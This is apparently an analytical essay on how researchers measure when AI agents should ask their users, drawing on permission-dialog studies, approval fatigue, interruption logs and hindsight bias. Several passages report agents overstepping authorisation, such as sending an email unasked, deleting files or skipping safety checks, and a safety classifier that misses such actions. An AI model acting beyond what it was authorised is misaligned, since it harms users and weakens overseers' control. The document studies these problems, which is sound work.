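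In a Google study, *Exploring decision making with Android's runtime permission dialogs using in-context surveys*, Bonné, Peddinti and colleagues (2017) followed 157 people on their own phones for six weeks. When a participant granted or denied a permission, a notification invited them to explain why. The question named the app and the data, as in "Why did you choose to allow Maps access to your Location?", so it still made sense if the person opened it a little later. The researchers took the answer options from an earlier open-ended survey and showed them in random order.

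Participants granted 84% of requests, but they were not always happy to. After 10% of grants, they disagreed with the statement that they didn't mind giving the app access. They made 10.2% of grants at least partly to get rid of the permission screen. Some denials may have been provisional, since in about 40% of them participants said that they could always grant the permission later.

At the end of the study, participants were "not at all comfortable" with 29% of the permissions the researchers asked about. The final survey included permissions from before the study and described the data more specifically, so this figure is not directly comparable with the 10%. For example, someone who had granted access to "storage" now learned that this included their photos.

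To avoid tiring participants, Bonné and colleagues asked about at most three permission decisions a day. As a result, they asked about 72% of the grants but only 62% of the denials, which raised the grant rate in their sample from 84% to 86%. The error is small, but a daily limit could cause a larger one in a study of agents if the important decisions come in bursts.

### Why an approval is not an escalation label

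The smartphone studies asked whether people would allow something. People's answers help to estimate p, the chance that a principal would object, but they don't establish whether the principal wanted to be asked. Answers to AI agents' permission prompts have the same limitation.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks by default before it runs commands or modifies files. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026), users accept 93% of these prompts. Users may also have wanted to see some of the prompts they accepted. For example, if they approved 93 out of 100 prompts and had wanted to see 30 of those, then 37 prompts were worth showing, including the 7 they rejected.

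| | Wanted to be asked | Did not want to be asked | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 30 | 63 | 93 |
| Refused | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| Total | 37 | 63 | 100 |

In this case, 37 prompts were warranted, not seven. A developer who treated every approved prompt as needless would train the agent to skip 30 of the 37 questions users wanted, and the agent would still get a perfect score on the developer's labels.

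The number 30 is invented, and the acceptance rate isn't enough to calculate a real one. If every prompt had a 7% chance of refusal, all 100 questions would be worth asking for the $200 video, where the threshold is 2%, and none for a $20 file, where it is 20%. Users would approve 93% of them in both cases. There is some direct evidence that people can want prompts they usually approve. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 22.4% of practitioners said they refuse blanket permissions and prefer to be asked each time.

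The zero in the table is an assumption too, because a user who refuses to let an agent delete the C drive may wish it had dropped the idea without asking. Some refusals are therefore over-escalations. The table also covers only actions that triggered a prompt. Claude Code reads and searches files without asking, so its acceptance rate can't show whether users wanted to be told about those actions.

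Approvals are not even reliable evidence that the user authorised the action. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), users who had written their own permission rules approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that their agents carried out. Anthropic found a related problem in an automated classifier it built to stand in for the human approver. In most of the missed dangerous actions that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. Anthropic notes that "one approval isn't a pattern", but the classifier sometimes counted the user's approval of a similar earlier action as consent to the new one.

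### A question that measures the right thing

The missing column needs a question of its own. For a random sample of the agent's requests, the software could follow the principal's decision with this:

*The agent asked before permanently deleting "client_cut.mp4". It could not be sure what you would say. At that moment, what would you have preferred it to do?*

- *Ask me, as it did*
- *Delete the file and tell me afterwards*
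- *Delete the file without telling me*
- *Leave the file alone without asking*
- *Not sure*

The second sentence is there because someone who has just approved a deletion knows that the answer was yes, so the agent's question can look pointless even though the agent could not have known the answer in advance. The words "at that moment" are there so that the principal takes the interruption into account. The options distinguish wanting to make the decision from wanting to be informed, and they let a principal who refused say that the agent should have known better. If the agent acted silently, the question can begin "The agent permanently deleted 'client_cut.mp4' without asking", and the options can be adjusted to match.

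Words like "wanted" may still mean different things to different people. Kapoor and Horvitz (2008) had this problem with the word "busy" in *Experience Sampling for Building Predictive User Models*, and solved it by tying the word to a concrete choice. They told participants to click "Busy" only if they wouldn't stop to look at an alert even when they knew it contained urgent information. An escalation study could similarly tell people to choose "Ask me" only if they would have been willing to stop what they were doing to answer.

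The principal must also understand the action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that approval prompts contributed to 31 of them by showing a command without its effect on the user's files. A request to run a setup script, for example, looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. A user who approves it hasn't knowingly accepted the consequences, and can't sensibly say whether they wanted to be consulted about them.

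### Approval fatigue

People give worse answers to even a well-worded question if they see it too often. Anthropic uses the term "approval fatigue" for when people stop paying close attention to what they approve. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) attributes it to users repeatedly approving prompts to keep the agent going. Researchers who study security warnings call a closely related effect "habituation", in which people pay less attention to a warning the more often they have seen it.

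One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees was worried about permissions at first, then noticed that the requests were all similar and stopped caring. In the survey, 47.7% of respondents said they read requests carefully, and people probably overstate how carefully they read. Salerno and colleagues conclude that developers shouldn't treat repeated approval as evidence that a user wants the agent to make the same decision for them in future.

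Fatigue probably doesn't affect every label equally. In the same survey, 76.6% said they were more careful with requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 63.6% with unexpected ones. Approval of a surprising deletion may therefore be better evidence of what a user wants than the fortieth approval of a routine command. But a dangerous action that looks routine would get as little attention as a routine one.

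*Oversight Has a Capacity* puts numbers on this process, though they come from a simulation and not from measurements of people. Let ℓ be the number of requests that a reviewer has already seen and C the number they can handle before tiring. The model assumes that they catch a dangerous action with probability

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C)).

If C is 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action up to the 25th request, 60% of them after 45 requests, and 20% from 65 onwards. In a simulation with 125 actions, 57% of the dangerous ones got through when the agent escalated everything. The best policy escalated 64% of actions and let 42% of the dangerous ones through. With C at 50, the best escalation rate was 72%. The best rate is below 100% because of the assumed curve, which nobody has yet fitted to real reviewers of agents.

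If the same assumption holds, fatigue also biases the labels. Suppose a fresh reviewer would refuse ten particular actions. If each one arrives after 45 other requests, the reviewer will refuse six and approve four, and a developer who learns from the approvals will count those four as acceptable. These mistakes all make the principal seem more permissive than they are, so collecting more answers from tired people won't cancel them out, as it partly would with random mistakes. Researchers can at least record how many requests came before each answer and check whether approvals become more common as the count rises.

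Some users switch the prompts off. Automatic approval contributed to 80 of the 290 reports in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, and those users would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of prompts per session. Because the study started from things that had gone wrong, it can't show how common this is among all users. But anyone who turns prompts off also stops producing approvals and refusals, so the remaining data underrepresent the people who find interruptions most disruptive, for whom it matters most that an agent asks only when the question is worth it.

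### Choosing when to interrupt

Researchers have to interrupt people to measure how disruptive an interruption is. Kapoor and Horvitz studied this problem with BusyBody, a program that learned to predict when office workers were busy from their computer activity, calendar and surroundings. To collect training data, the program occasionally prompted workers to say whether they were busy. For two weeks, 37 people at Microsoft each used one of four versions, which differed in how they chose when to prompt them.

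The simplest version prompted the person at random. The second prompted them when it estimated a 25% to 75% chance that they were busy. The third calculated the value of information, as in Dong and colleagues' rule for agents, by comparing the expected improvement in its later predictions with the cost of a question, set at $2 if the person was busy and $1 if not. The fourth did the same but could also set old answers aside and bring them back when circumstances changed, for instance when someone took their laptop home.

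| How the program chose when to ask | Questions per day | Final accuracy | Answers that were "busy" | Annoyance (1–10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 21.4 | 65.8% | 73% | 7.4 |
| When uncertain | 19.7 | 62.8% | 64% | 6.4 |
| Value of information | 16.2 | 71.0% | 63% | 6.2 |
| Value of information, with forgetting | 4.7 | 69.8% | 47% | 4.9 |

The most selective version asked less than a quarter as many questions as the random one and predicted at least as well. Each group had only nine or ten people, so accuracy differences of a few points mean little, but the drop in the number of questions is large. Uncertainty alone was a poor reason to ask. The version that relied on it interrupted people almost as often as the random one and had the lowest accuracy.

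This efficiency makes the answers a biased measure of how people feel in general. People were busy for 73% of the random questions but only 47% of those from the most selective version, which tried to avoid bad moments. From the second set of answers alone, a reader would conclude that these workers were usually free. Similarly, a study that asks about escalation only at convenient moments will overestimate how much people welcome their agent's questions.

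Kapoor and Horvitz avoided this mistake when they measured accuracy. Every version of BusyBody also asked roughly two questions an hour at random times, and they tested the predictions on those answers. A study of escalation could likewise use a selective set of questions for training and a smaller random set for measurement. However, participants couldn't tell the random questions from the others, so the random ones contributed to every annoyance score in the table.

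How much an interruption bothers someone also depends on things the software can't observe. One participant noticed that the questions annoyed them more when they were stressed about other things. If that person says they didn't want to be asked about a deletion, the answer may reflect their stress more than the importance of the file. Occasionally asking how busy the person is would help separate the two, but it would add another question.

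Of the 36 participants who completed the final survey, 24 thought the system would be better if it asked questions only during a training phase of a few days. Kapoor and Horvitz, in *Principles of Lifelong Learning for Predictive User Modeling*, argue that the program should keep asking after such a phase, weighing the burden of each new label against its long-term benefit. An agent's principal would probably need some continued questioning, because new projects bring files and risks that didn't exist in the first week.

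### How prompts change the task

In-the-moment prompts also affect the behaviour they are meant to record. In the 2018 smartphone study, many participants were surprised by how often the prompts appeared. Only three of the 37 said the prompts annoyed them, but Wijesekera and colleagues report that the surprise made people think more about access to their sensitive data. Participants denied 20% of requests in the first phase and 26% in the second. The prompts may have made them more cautious, but the method for selecting requests also differed between the two phases, so the increase isn't clear evidence that they did.

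With an agent, a researcher's question can also change the rest of the task. A question about one video may prompt the principal to open the folder, notice that several files belong to clients and tell the agent to leave them all alone. The agent then never reaches the decisions that the researcher had planned to ask about. A principal who changes no instructions may still watch the agent more closely for the rest of the afternoon, and so need fewer questions from it than usual.

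Researchers can measure these effects by turning off the research questions in randomly chosen weeks. The agent would still make its ordinary permission requests, and users could still interrupt it unprompted. If users approve 93% of requests in those weeks but 85% in the weeks with research questions, the questions are changing how they supervise the agent.

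## Logs and later review

Researchers can study the approvals, refusals and interruptions in an agent's log without questioning anyone, so they don't disturb the work. Interruptions are the most promising part of the record because a principal may stop an agent over something it did without asking, while approvals and refusals exist only where the agent asked.

### What interruptions record

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines interruptions in Claude Code through automated, privacy-preserving analysis. A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks something or is interrupted. Users with around ten sessions of experience interrupt in about 5% of turns, and more experienced users in about 9%. Experienced users are also more likely to approve all actions automatically, doing so in over 40% of sessions by 750 sessions, compared with roughly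 20% among users with fewer than 50.

More automatic approval suggests that users trust the agent more, which seems to conflict with the rise in interruptions. Anthropic explains both trends as a change in how people supervise. Newcomers check each action before it happens and rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. Anthropic acknowledges other possible explanations. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, and Claude Code's default settings push newcomers towards approving each action by hand.

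An interruption rate depends on how someone supervises as well as on what they want. Suppose three principals would all object to an agent deleting the video in the Downloads folder. The first approves actions by hand and refuses the deletion. The second has turned on automatic approval but is watching, and interrupts. The third has also turned on automatic approval but is at lunch, so the log contains no objection even though this person wants the same thing as the other two.

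People also interrupt for reasons unrelated to escalation. Anthropic had its model Claude sort a sample of 500,000 interruptions by cause. The most common cause, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or corrections, which the agent might have obtained by asking at the right time. But 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, 7% because the user had received enough help to continue alone, and 5% because the user changed the requirements. Most of the interruptions in these three groups, which total 29%, probably had little to do with anything the agent should have asked. Another 7% came from users who wanted to take the next step themselves, such as deploying the code. Some of them may have wanted the agent to stop and check before that step, while others may have no longer needed the agent. These causes cover about two-thirds of interruptions, and privacy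 rules kept researchers from reading the sessions to check Claude's sorting.

It can also be hard to tell which action an interruption was about. The median turn lasts around 45 seconds, but by early January 2026 the longest 0.1% lasted over 45 minutes. Someone who stops the agent after half an hour may have only just noticed a mistake it made in the second minute. If a developer then labels the latest action as the reason for the interruption, the agent will learn to ask about the wrong thing.

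### Predicting when people step in

Huq, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, collected more detailed records. Twenty people each completed 20 web tasks with an agent they could pause or override at any time. Half the tasks came from an existing benchmark and half were the participants' own. The resulting dataset, CowCorpus, has 400 task records containing more than 4,200 human and agent actions.

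Participants stepped in to correct the agent's mistakes, to enforce their preferences, and to help with pages the agent handled badly, such as those with complicated menus. Of these reasons, preferences are the most relevant to escalation. Some people realised they cared about the brand of toothpaste only when they saw the agent choosing one, so a question about brands would have been useful. Asking about a menu the agent couldn't operate would have been a request for help, which is a different skill to train.

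The researchers measured how often each participant intervened, how much of the work they did, how late they stepped in and how often they handed control back. A clustering algorithm then sorted the participants into four groups. "Takeover" users intervened rarely and late, and tended to finish the task themselves. "Hands-on" users intervened often and took turns with the agent. "Collaborative" users made short, early interventions and consistently handed control back. "Hands-off" users let the agent work. Since the researchers chose the number of groups and had only 20 participants, the styles are better treated as a useful description than as natural types.

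Huq and colleagues then trained models to predict, at each step, whether the person would intervene. They report accuracy gains of 61.4 and 63.4 percentage points for two open-weight models. The larger model, Gemma 27B, improved from 23.9% to 85.3%. However, people intervened in only about one step in seven, so a program that never predicts an intervention also scores 85.3%.

A more revealing measure is the F1 score for interventions, which combines precision (the share of predicted interventions that happened) with recall (the share of actual interventions that the model predicted):

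F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

| Predictor | Accuracy | F1 for interventions |
|---|---|---|
| Never predict an intervention | 85.3% | 0 |
| Always predict an intervention | 14.7% | 0.257 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, without training on this data | 68.1% | 0.286 |
| Gemma 27B before training | 23.9% | 0.264 |
| Gemma 27B after training | 85.3% | 0.302 |

Of the 251 steps in the test set, 37 (14.7%) were interventions. The trained model's scores imply that it predicted eight of those 37 and raised eight false alarms. Its main improvement was that it no longer predicted an intervention at almost every step. This would make an agent much less annoying, but the agent would still fail to ask most of the questions it should.

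Users seemed to like the result. Sixteen people tried an agent that asked for input only when a model predicted they would intervene, and they rated it on average 36.8% higher than users had earlier rated the agent without this feature. But only four of them had taken part in the original study, and the other 12 had never used the earlier agent, so the comparison is largely between different people.

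The researchers left the hands-off group out of training and testing because its records contained no interventions. This was reasonable for a study of when people intervene. But for a developer who wants to know what people would have liked the agent to raise, it leaves out the users the log is least informative about. They may have been happy with everything the agent did, or they may not have been watching closely.

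### Selective labelling

The hands-off group is an extreme case of selective labelling, in which only some cases have labels and whether a case has one is related to what the label would be. An unwanted action appears in the log as an interruption only if the principal notices it and thinks it is worth stopping the agent.

Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, and the principal would have wanted it to raise 50 of them. The principal notices 20 of those 50 and interrupts 15 times. The principal also interrupts 10 times for other reasons, such as the agent being slow.

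| | Wanted it raised | Did not want it raised | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interrupted | 15 | 10 | 25 |
| Did not interrupt | 35 | 940 | 975 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

A developer who treats interruptions as escalation labels will conclude that the principal wanted to hear about 2.5% of actions, when the true figure is 5%. The labels' precision is 15/25, or 60%, and their recall is 15/50, or 30%. The low recall comes from two separate losses:

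recall = share noticed × share of those interrupted = 20/50 × 15/20 = 30%.

A developer using these labels would also penalise a perfect agent. If the agent raised exactly the 50 matters that the principal cared about, the developer would count 35 of them as needless and mark it down for missing 10 others that nobody wanted raised. An agent that raised exactly the matters in the log would get full marks despite missing 35 of the 50.

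A larger log of the same kind wouldn't help, because 100,000 actions would produce 2,500 interruptions with errors at the same rate. A plausible overall rate of interruptions doesn't show that the labels are correct either. If the principal had interrupted 35 times for other reasons instead of 10, the log would show the right rate of 5%, but only 15 of its 50 labels would be correct. Statistical corrections require an estimate of how likely the principal was to notice and interrupt each kind of action, which an ordinary log doesn't provide.

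Selective labelling also affects test sets. For its report on Claude Code's auto mode, Anthropic tested the classifier that stands in for a human approver on three sets of actions:

| Test set | Size | Error measured | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tool calls by Anthropic employees | 10,000 | Harmless actions blocked | 0.4% |
| Real "overeager" actions, beyond what the user authorised | 52 | Dangerous actions missed | 17% |
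| Synthetic attempts to leak data | 1,000 | Dangerous actions missed | 5.7% |

The classifier's miss rate was three times as high on the real dangerous actions as on the synthetic ones. The synthetic cases may be too easy, but the two sets also contain different kinds of danger. The synthetic cases were all attempts to send data where it shouldn't go. Anthropic's examples of overeager behaviour include deleting things and skipping safety checks, where the user's request can look like permission. Someone who asks an agent to clean up old branches of their code may or may not mean the copies on a shared server, but few requests could be mistaken for permission to send passwords to a stranger. A cleaner comparison would use synthetic versions of the 52 real actions.

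The 17% miss rate is also imprecise, since it amounts to about nine of 52 actions, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9% to 30%. Anthropic took the 52 actions from sessions in which an employee had denied the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so they don't include dangerous actions that nobody noticed. If the classifier also tends to miss those, its true miss rate is higher than 17%.

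### Asking the principal afterwards

Later review can supply labels for actions that the principal did not object to at the time. In *Assistant or Actor?*, 20 computer-science students used an agent called OpenClaw for five tasks and rated each task on five-point scales immediately afterwards. In one task, the agent wrote an email to a professor and sent it without showing it to the student first. The students rated the task's success at 3.70 on average, but their wish that the agent would ask before acting averaged 4.65, compared with 2.40 to 2.85 for the other tasks. All 20 complained in their comments that the agent had sent the email without asking, and 18 wanted a preview.

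The researchers call this delegation regret. The person accepts that the agent did the job competently but regrets that it acted beyond what they would have authorised. One student admitted telling the agent to send the email but still thought it should have paused for someone to review it. The log of that session would contain the instruction, followed by the sent email. A developer reading it would probably conclude, wrongly, that the student hadn't wanted the agent to check first.

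Some students also wished the agent had told them more. When it planned a schedule, eight of the 20 students were surprised that it had saved a file in their folder. The students rated the task's success at 4.30 on average, and one complained that the agent hadn't mentioned the file.

The students' unanimity about the email is slightly weaker evidence than it seems, because the survey asked them to name the most confusing or risky aspect of each task, which invited them to find a risk. The email also had the lowest success rating of the five tasks, so some of the discontent may have been about its quality. And the students used a test account and invented documents, so they had to imagine the consequences. But their objection that the agent didn't ask is more convincing because no disaster had occurred to influence their judgment.

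The students gave their answers within minutes. *Babysitting AI Agents*, a Microsoft-led study, shows how much people leave out when they report from memory. It first asked 73 experienced users to describe a time when an agent had failed to meet their expectations. Only 36 described a specific experience that counted as a failure of delegation, and their accounts covered 14 of the study's 23 types of failure. Each participant then read scenarios about five of the types, and together they reported having experienced all 23.

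How often people recalled a type of failure without help had almost no relationship to how often they recognised it in the scenarios. The rank correlation was −0.06, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship. Excessive flattery or apology was the clearest example: 13 of the 16 people who read about it had experienced it, but nobody had mentioned it unprompted. Forgetting may not be the only explanation. People asked for one failure will probably choose something more serious than flattery, and 36 accounts spread over 23 types are too few for a precise correlation. Still, a developer who relies on what users remember will get a poor picture of the failures they experience.

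Participants also rated how serious each type of failure was and how easy it was to notice. More serious types tended to be harder to notice (rank correlation −0.61). Under-escalation was among the serious types that people thought they might miss, while over-escalation was among the least serious, at 1.93 out of 5. Selective labelling is therefore a bigger problem, because the log will be missing many of the most serious failures.

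In the example of 1,000 actions, suppose that 25 of the 50 actions the principal wanted raised were obvious and 25 were hidden. Suppose also that the principal interrupted 14 of the obvious ones and one of the hidden ones. An agent trained on those interruptions would learn to ask about the obvious actions, which the principal could often have caught anyway, and to stay silent about the hidden ones, where a question was the principal's best protection.

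These ratings came from people reading scenarios, and those who had experienced a failure rated it as milder and easier to notice than did those who had only imagined it. Part of the correlation may therefore reflect familiarity. The prompted reports still leave out failures that people never noticed.

### Labels from a model that knows what happened next

A model can review far more actions than the principal could, and it doesn't have to rely on memory. In *Learning When and How to Intervene*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5.5 to build SWE-Intervene, a set of 6,923 decision points from the records of coding agents. For each one, GPT-5.5 read the task, the history, the action the agent was about to take and what happened afterwards. It then judged whether the agent should have gone ahead, reconsidered with some feedback, or paused to get help from a human.

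People then audited 2,252 cases in which the model had labelled the agent as needing to be stopped, and rejected 570 of those labels (25.3%). In many of the rejected cases, the agent's action was imperfect but recoverable, the agent was already fixing the problem, or it didn't yet need anything from a human. Because the audit concentrated on proposed interventions, it was much better suited to removing needless ones than to finding cases where the model had missed a needed intervention.

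Natural cases that called for a pause were rare, so Zhao and colleagues added some from conversations in which a coding agent had asked its user a question. They removed the question and the answer, and kept the case only if the agent had needed the information to make progress. This method produces realistic examples, but it can only find matters that some agent has already asked about.

The researchers had a "teacher" model judge whether to intervene in each action after seeing what happened next. They then trained a smaller model to imitate those judgments from the history and the proposed action alone. When the smaller model supervised a coding agent on 50 tasks, the number solved rose from 15 to 22. When it was trained on judgments from a teacher that hadn't seen what happened next, the number was 18. Hindsight therefore seems useful, at least for this purpose.

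But the purpose was task completion, and the labels record whether intervening would have made it more likely. The agent in the student study completed its task when it sent the email, and an agent that deletes the video also finishes cleaning the folder. Neither needed anything from its principal to make progress, so both would probably get the label "go ahead", even if the principal minded a great deal. Such labels are better evidence of when an agent needs missing facts than of when it should ask permission or report news.

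Each record also contains only one version of events. If an agent made a strange edit and the task later failed, the failure doesn't prove that stopping the edit would have saved the task. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their labels are judgments rather than measured differences between outcomes. When they evaluated their finished system's interventions, they hid how each task ended from the judge, because bad advice can look good when a task happens to succeed. The judge found that 109 of the 242 interventions were helpful, 106 made no difference and 27 were harmful.

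### Hindsight bias and outcome bias

Human reviewers who know how things turned out have a similar problem, because hindsight bias makes an event seem more likely than it did beforehand. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper, describes the classic experiments. Students read a short account of the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, and estimated the probabilities of four possible endings. The average estimate for a British victory was 33.8% among students who didn't know the ending and 57.2% among those whose account included an extra sentence reporting that the British won.

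Fischhoff repeated this with other events and with false endings. In all 24 comparisons, people who had read that something happened gave it a higher probability, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. In another experiment, he told people the ending and asked them to answer as if they didn't know it. The instruction barely helped, and the difference was still 9.2 points.

Fischhoff also calculated that hearing about an outcome roughly doubled the odds that people gave it. A shift of that size could easily change an escalation label. Suppose there was a 1.5% chance that the principal would object to losing the $200 video. The expected loss was $3, so a question that cost $4 wasn't worth asking. If a reviewer who knows that the principal objected doubles the odds, the chance rises to just under 3% and the expected loss to almost $6. The reviewer then concludes that the agent should have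 asked, although the agent made the right decision given what it knew.

Later research is less uniform. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, a replication catalogue entry, lists one success and two failures. The success, with 890 participants, repeated the experiment in which people tried to ignore the outcome. In *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, participants could correct themselves when asked for a foresight judgment, lowering the average probability they gave the actual outcome from 58.85% under hindsight instructions to 49.22%. The bias can also affect one kind of judgment and not another. In *Older and younger adults’ hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes*, people remembered their expectations as closer to the outcome than they had been, but rated the outcome as less foreseeable and less inevitable than before.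 For labelling, this suggests that asking reviewers for both hindsight and foresight judgments may help, but relying on this would be risky.

Outcome bias is different, because it affects people even when they know the odds. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, asked 20 students to rate medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician chose a heart operation that would relieve a man's pain and add five years to his life expectancy but killed 8% of patients. The students gave the decision an average of 0.85 if the man survived and −0.05 if he died, though the physician knew the same things in both versions. Across 140 pairs of ratings for cases that differed only in outcome, the students rated the decision higher after a success in 44.3% of pairs and higher after a failure in 9.3%.

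A much larger replication found the same bias. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, showed each of 692 people only one version of the heart case, so nobody could compare the two endings. Ratings after success and failure differed by 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations. The difference was still 0.64 among people who said that outcomes shouldn't count.

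An agent that was merely unlucky may therefore get an unfair label. But bad outcomes are usually rare, so a reviewer who judges by results will more often be too lenient. Suppose an agent deletes 100 videos without asking, and each deletion has a 5% chance of causing a $200 loss. The expected loss is $10 per video, so a question that costs $4 is worth asking every time. About 95 of the deletions will be harmless. The reviewer will approve of those and blame the agent only for the other five or so, even though it should have asked about all 100.

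Baron and Hershey point out that outcomes can still help someone estimate the chances in a series of similar decisions, or reveal something about what the decision-maker knew. The five losses in 100 deletions are good evidence that the probability is around 5%. But it is a mistake to judge the decision behind a single deletion by its result.

### Hiding the outcome

The obvious remedy is to hide the outcome from reviewers at first. A researcher can cut the log just before an action, show the reviewer the instructions, the history and the proposed action, and ask whether the agent should have raised it. The researcher records the answer as the label, then reveals what happened and asks how much harm it did, to help estimate L.

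The choice of cases must not reveal their outcomes to reviewers. If reviewers know that every case comes from an incident or a failed task, they can guess that something went wrong. The researcher should therefore include actions that turned out well, preferably by sampling at random from the whole log. Random sampling also covers actions that the principal never interrupted, so it partly addresses the selective-labelling problem.

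Hiding the outcome works best when the reviewers are strangers, who don't know what happened to the principal afterward. The principal often does know, and people in Fischhoff's experiment couldn't set such knowledge aside when asked to. A researcher can question the principal before the consequences are clear, but that may leave only a few days after a file is deleted, or only until the reply arrives after an email is sent. After that, the researcher can ask strangers instead, but they know too little about the principal.

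A truncated log may also omit things that mattered at the time. If the principal mentioned over lunch that the video belonged to a client, the log won't contain the remark. It also may not show that three other agents were waiting for answers. Gaps like these can make the agent look better or worse than it was, and the reviewer can't always tell that anything is missing.

Even a complete record can't recreate the interruption. A question about the video seems like almost no trouble to a reviewer who has no other work to get back to. The principal might sincerely say on a quiet Friday that the agent should have asked, even though the same question would have annoyed them on Thursday afternoon, when they were busy.

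## Studies comparing advance answers with later choices

The principal of the Downloads agent can express a wish about deletions in several ways. They can set a rule on Monday, such as "ask me before you delete anything". They can answer a question about an imaginary case, such as the deletion of a $200 video. Or they can decide on Thursday whether the agent may delete the real video, and live with the result. Researchers often call both the rule and the answer "stated preferences", and some count choices between imaginary cases as behaviour.

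Someone who writes a rule has to think of every file it will cover. Someone who answers about a case has to imagine only one file, but a researcher has picked the details. Someone who makes a real choice also faces the consequences and everything the description left out. If a study finds that people's rules differ from their answers about cases, it hasn't shown that either differs from what they would do with a real file.

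### Rules, cases and a simulated day

The study closest to escalation is *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, an August 2026 experiment with 113 US residents who worked outside the software industry. They first answered eight questions about described cases, two each on spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data. One question was about an assistant that decides to permanently delete an old record the user hadn't asked it to touch. The possible answers were to do it automatically, to ask first, or never to do it.

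Participants then supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 scripted actions. Eleven were necessary for the user's assigned tasks, and the other seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. One group of 34 approved or denied every action. For a second group of 44, a model had already approved eight actions, and participants decided on the other ten, including all the overreach. The remaining 35 set a standing rule for each of the four categories, choosing from the same three options, and then decided only on actions that fell under an "ask" rule.

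On actions that had a matching advance question, outcomes agreed with people's earlier answers 75.2% of the time in the first group and 74.1% in the second, the rule-writers. These figures are hard to interpret because an action either ran or didn't, while the earlier answer could be "ask me first", and the paper doesn't define which outcome agrees with that. If a prompt counts as agreement, every "ask" answer in the first group agreed automatically, since those participants got a prompt for every action. If only an approval counts, the figures partly measure how often people approved actions they had wanted to be asked about. The published counts imply that "ask" made up between 37% and 61% of the rule-writers' advance answers, so the missing definition could change the result a lot.

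Comparing the cases with the rules is more informative. The rule-writers chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "do it automatically" for 10. In 66 instances, a participant had answered the two cases in a category differently, and 53 of these led to an "ask" rule, which is a natural compromise. But in another 22 instances, the participant had said "never" twice or "do it automatically" twice, and only 11 of these led to the matching rule, while 10 led to "ask". People can apparently be firm about two cases and still not want to commit themselves on every similar case, which seems reasonable because a rule also covers cases they haven't thought of.

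An "ask" rule is an escalation label because it records that the person wants the agent to raise such matters, whatever they then decide. The rule-writers approved 133 of the 199 overreach actions put to them, a much higher share than in the other groups. Those approvals don't contradict the rule, just as an approval in a real log doesn't show that the question was unwelcome.

| | Decided on every action | A model handled some actions | Wrote rules |
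|---|---|---|---|
| Overreach actions in total | 238 | 308 | 245 |
| Put to the participant | 238 | 308 | 199 |
| Approved, as a share of those put to them | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Ran, as a share of the total | 40.3% | 46.1% | 60.4% |

The approval rates in the third row aren't directly comparable, because the rules determined which actions the rule-writers were asked about. Their "never" rules blocked 31 overreach actions without a prompt. The people who wrote those rules would probably have refused most of the 31, so the 66.8% leaves out many likely refusals. The effect is clearest for private messages, where rule-writers approved 17 of the 23 requests to read them, or 74%. Ten other people had blocked such requests in advance and two had allowed them, so the assistant read the messages of 19 out of 35 people, or 54%.

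The last row counts every overreach action, which removes this selection. The gap between the rule-writers and the first group shrinks from 26.5 to 20.1 points, so the selection explains only part of it. The rule-writers may have felt they had already taken precautions, but this experiment can't be used to test that. The researcher also added 19 people to the rule-writing group after random assignment had ended, though the gap was at least as large without them.

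Some people seem to have changed their minds. Rule-writers received 56 requests for overreach actions after answering "never" to the matching advance question, and they approved 24. Selection affects this result too, because anyone who had followed up their "never" with a "never" rule didn't get a request. The wording also differed. The advance questions stated that the user hadn't asked for the add-on, the public post or the deletion, while the prompts during the day only described the action, for example "Buy a $25 airport lounge pass", and left participants to notice that it wasn't part of the task. Some of the 24 approvals may therefore come from people who still objected to unrequested purchases but didn't recognise one.

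The experiment compares people's rules with their answers about imaginary cases, and those answers with later ones about more detailed imaginary cases. None of the choices had real consequences, so nobody paid $25 for the lounge pass or missed out on a lounge by refusing it. In the smartphone field studies, people denied far fewer requests once a denial could affect the app, so people might also decide differently about real accounts.

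### Written instructions and paid choices

Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, did attach consequences to choices, though the choices were between lotteries. Their 267 participants first chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs. With those choices still on view, they wrote general instructions for an AI agent that would make similar choices for them. They then made 13 new choices themselves. Their bonus depended on one randomly drawn decision, made either by the participant in the final round or by an agent on their behalf. Participants therefore had a financial reason to write useful instructions and to choose what they preferred. They didn't know that the researchers would use the final choices to grade the agents, so they had no reason to make those choices match their instructions.

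Ellis and Huang gave one agent a participant's first 13 choices and another agent the written instructions. The agent given past choices correctly predicted 74% of the new choices, and the agent given instructions predicted 71%. An agent given no information about the participant predicted 65%.

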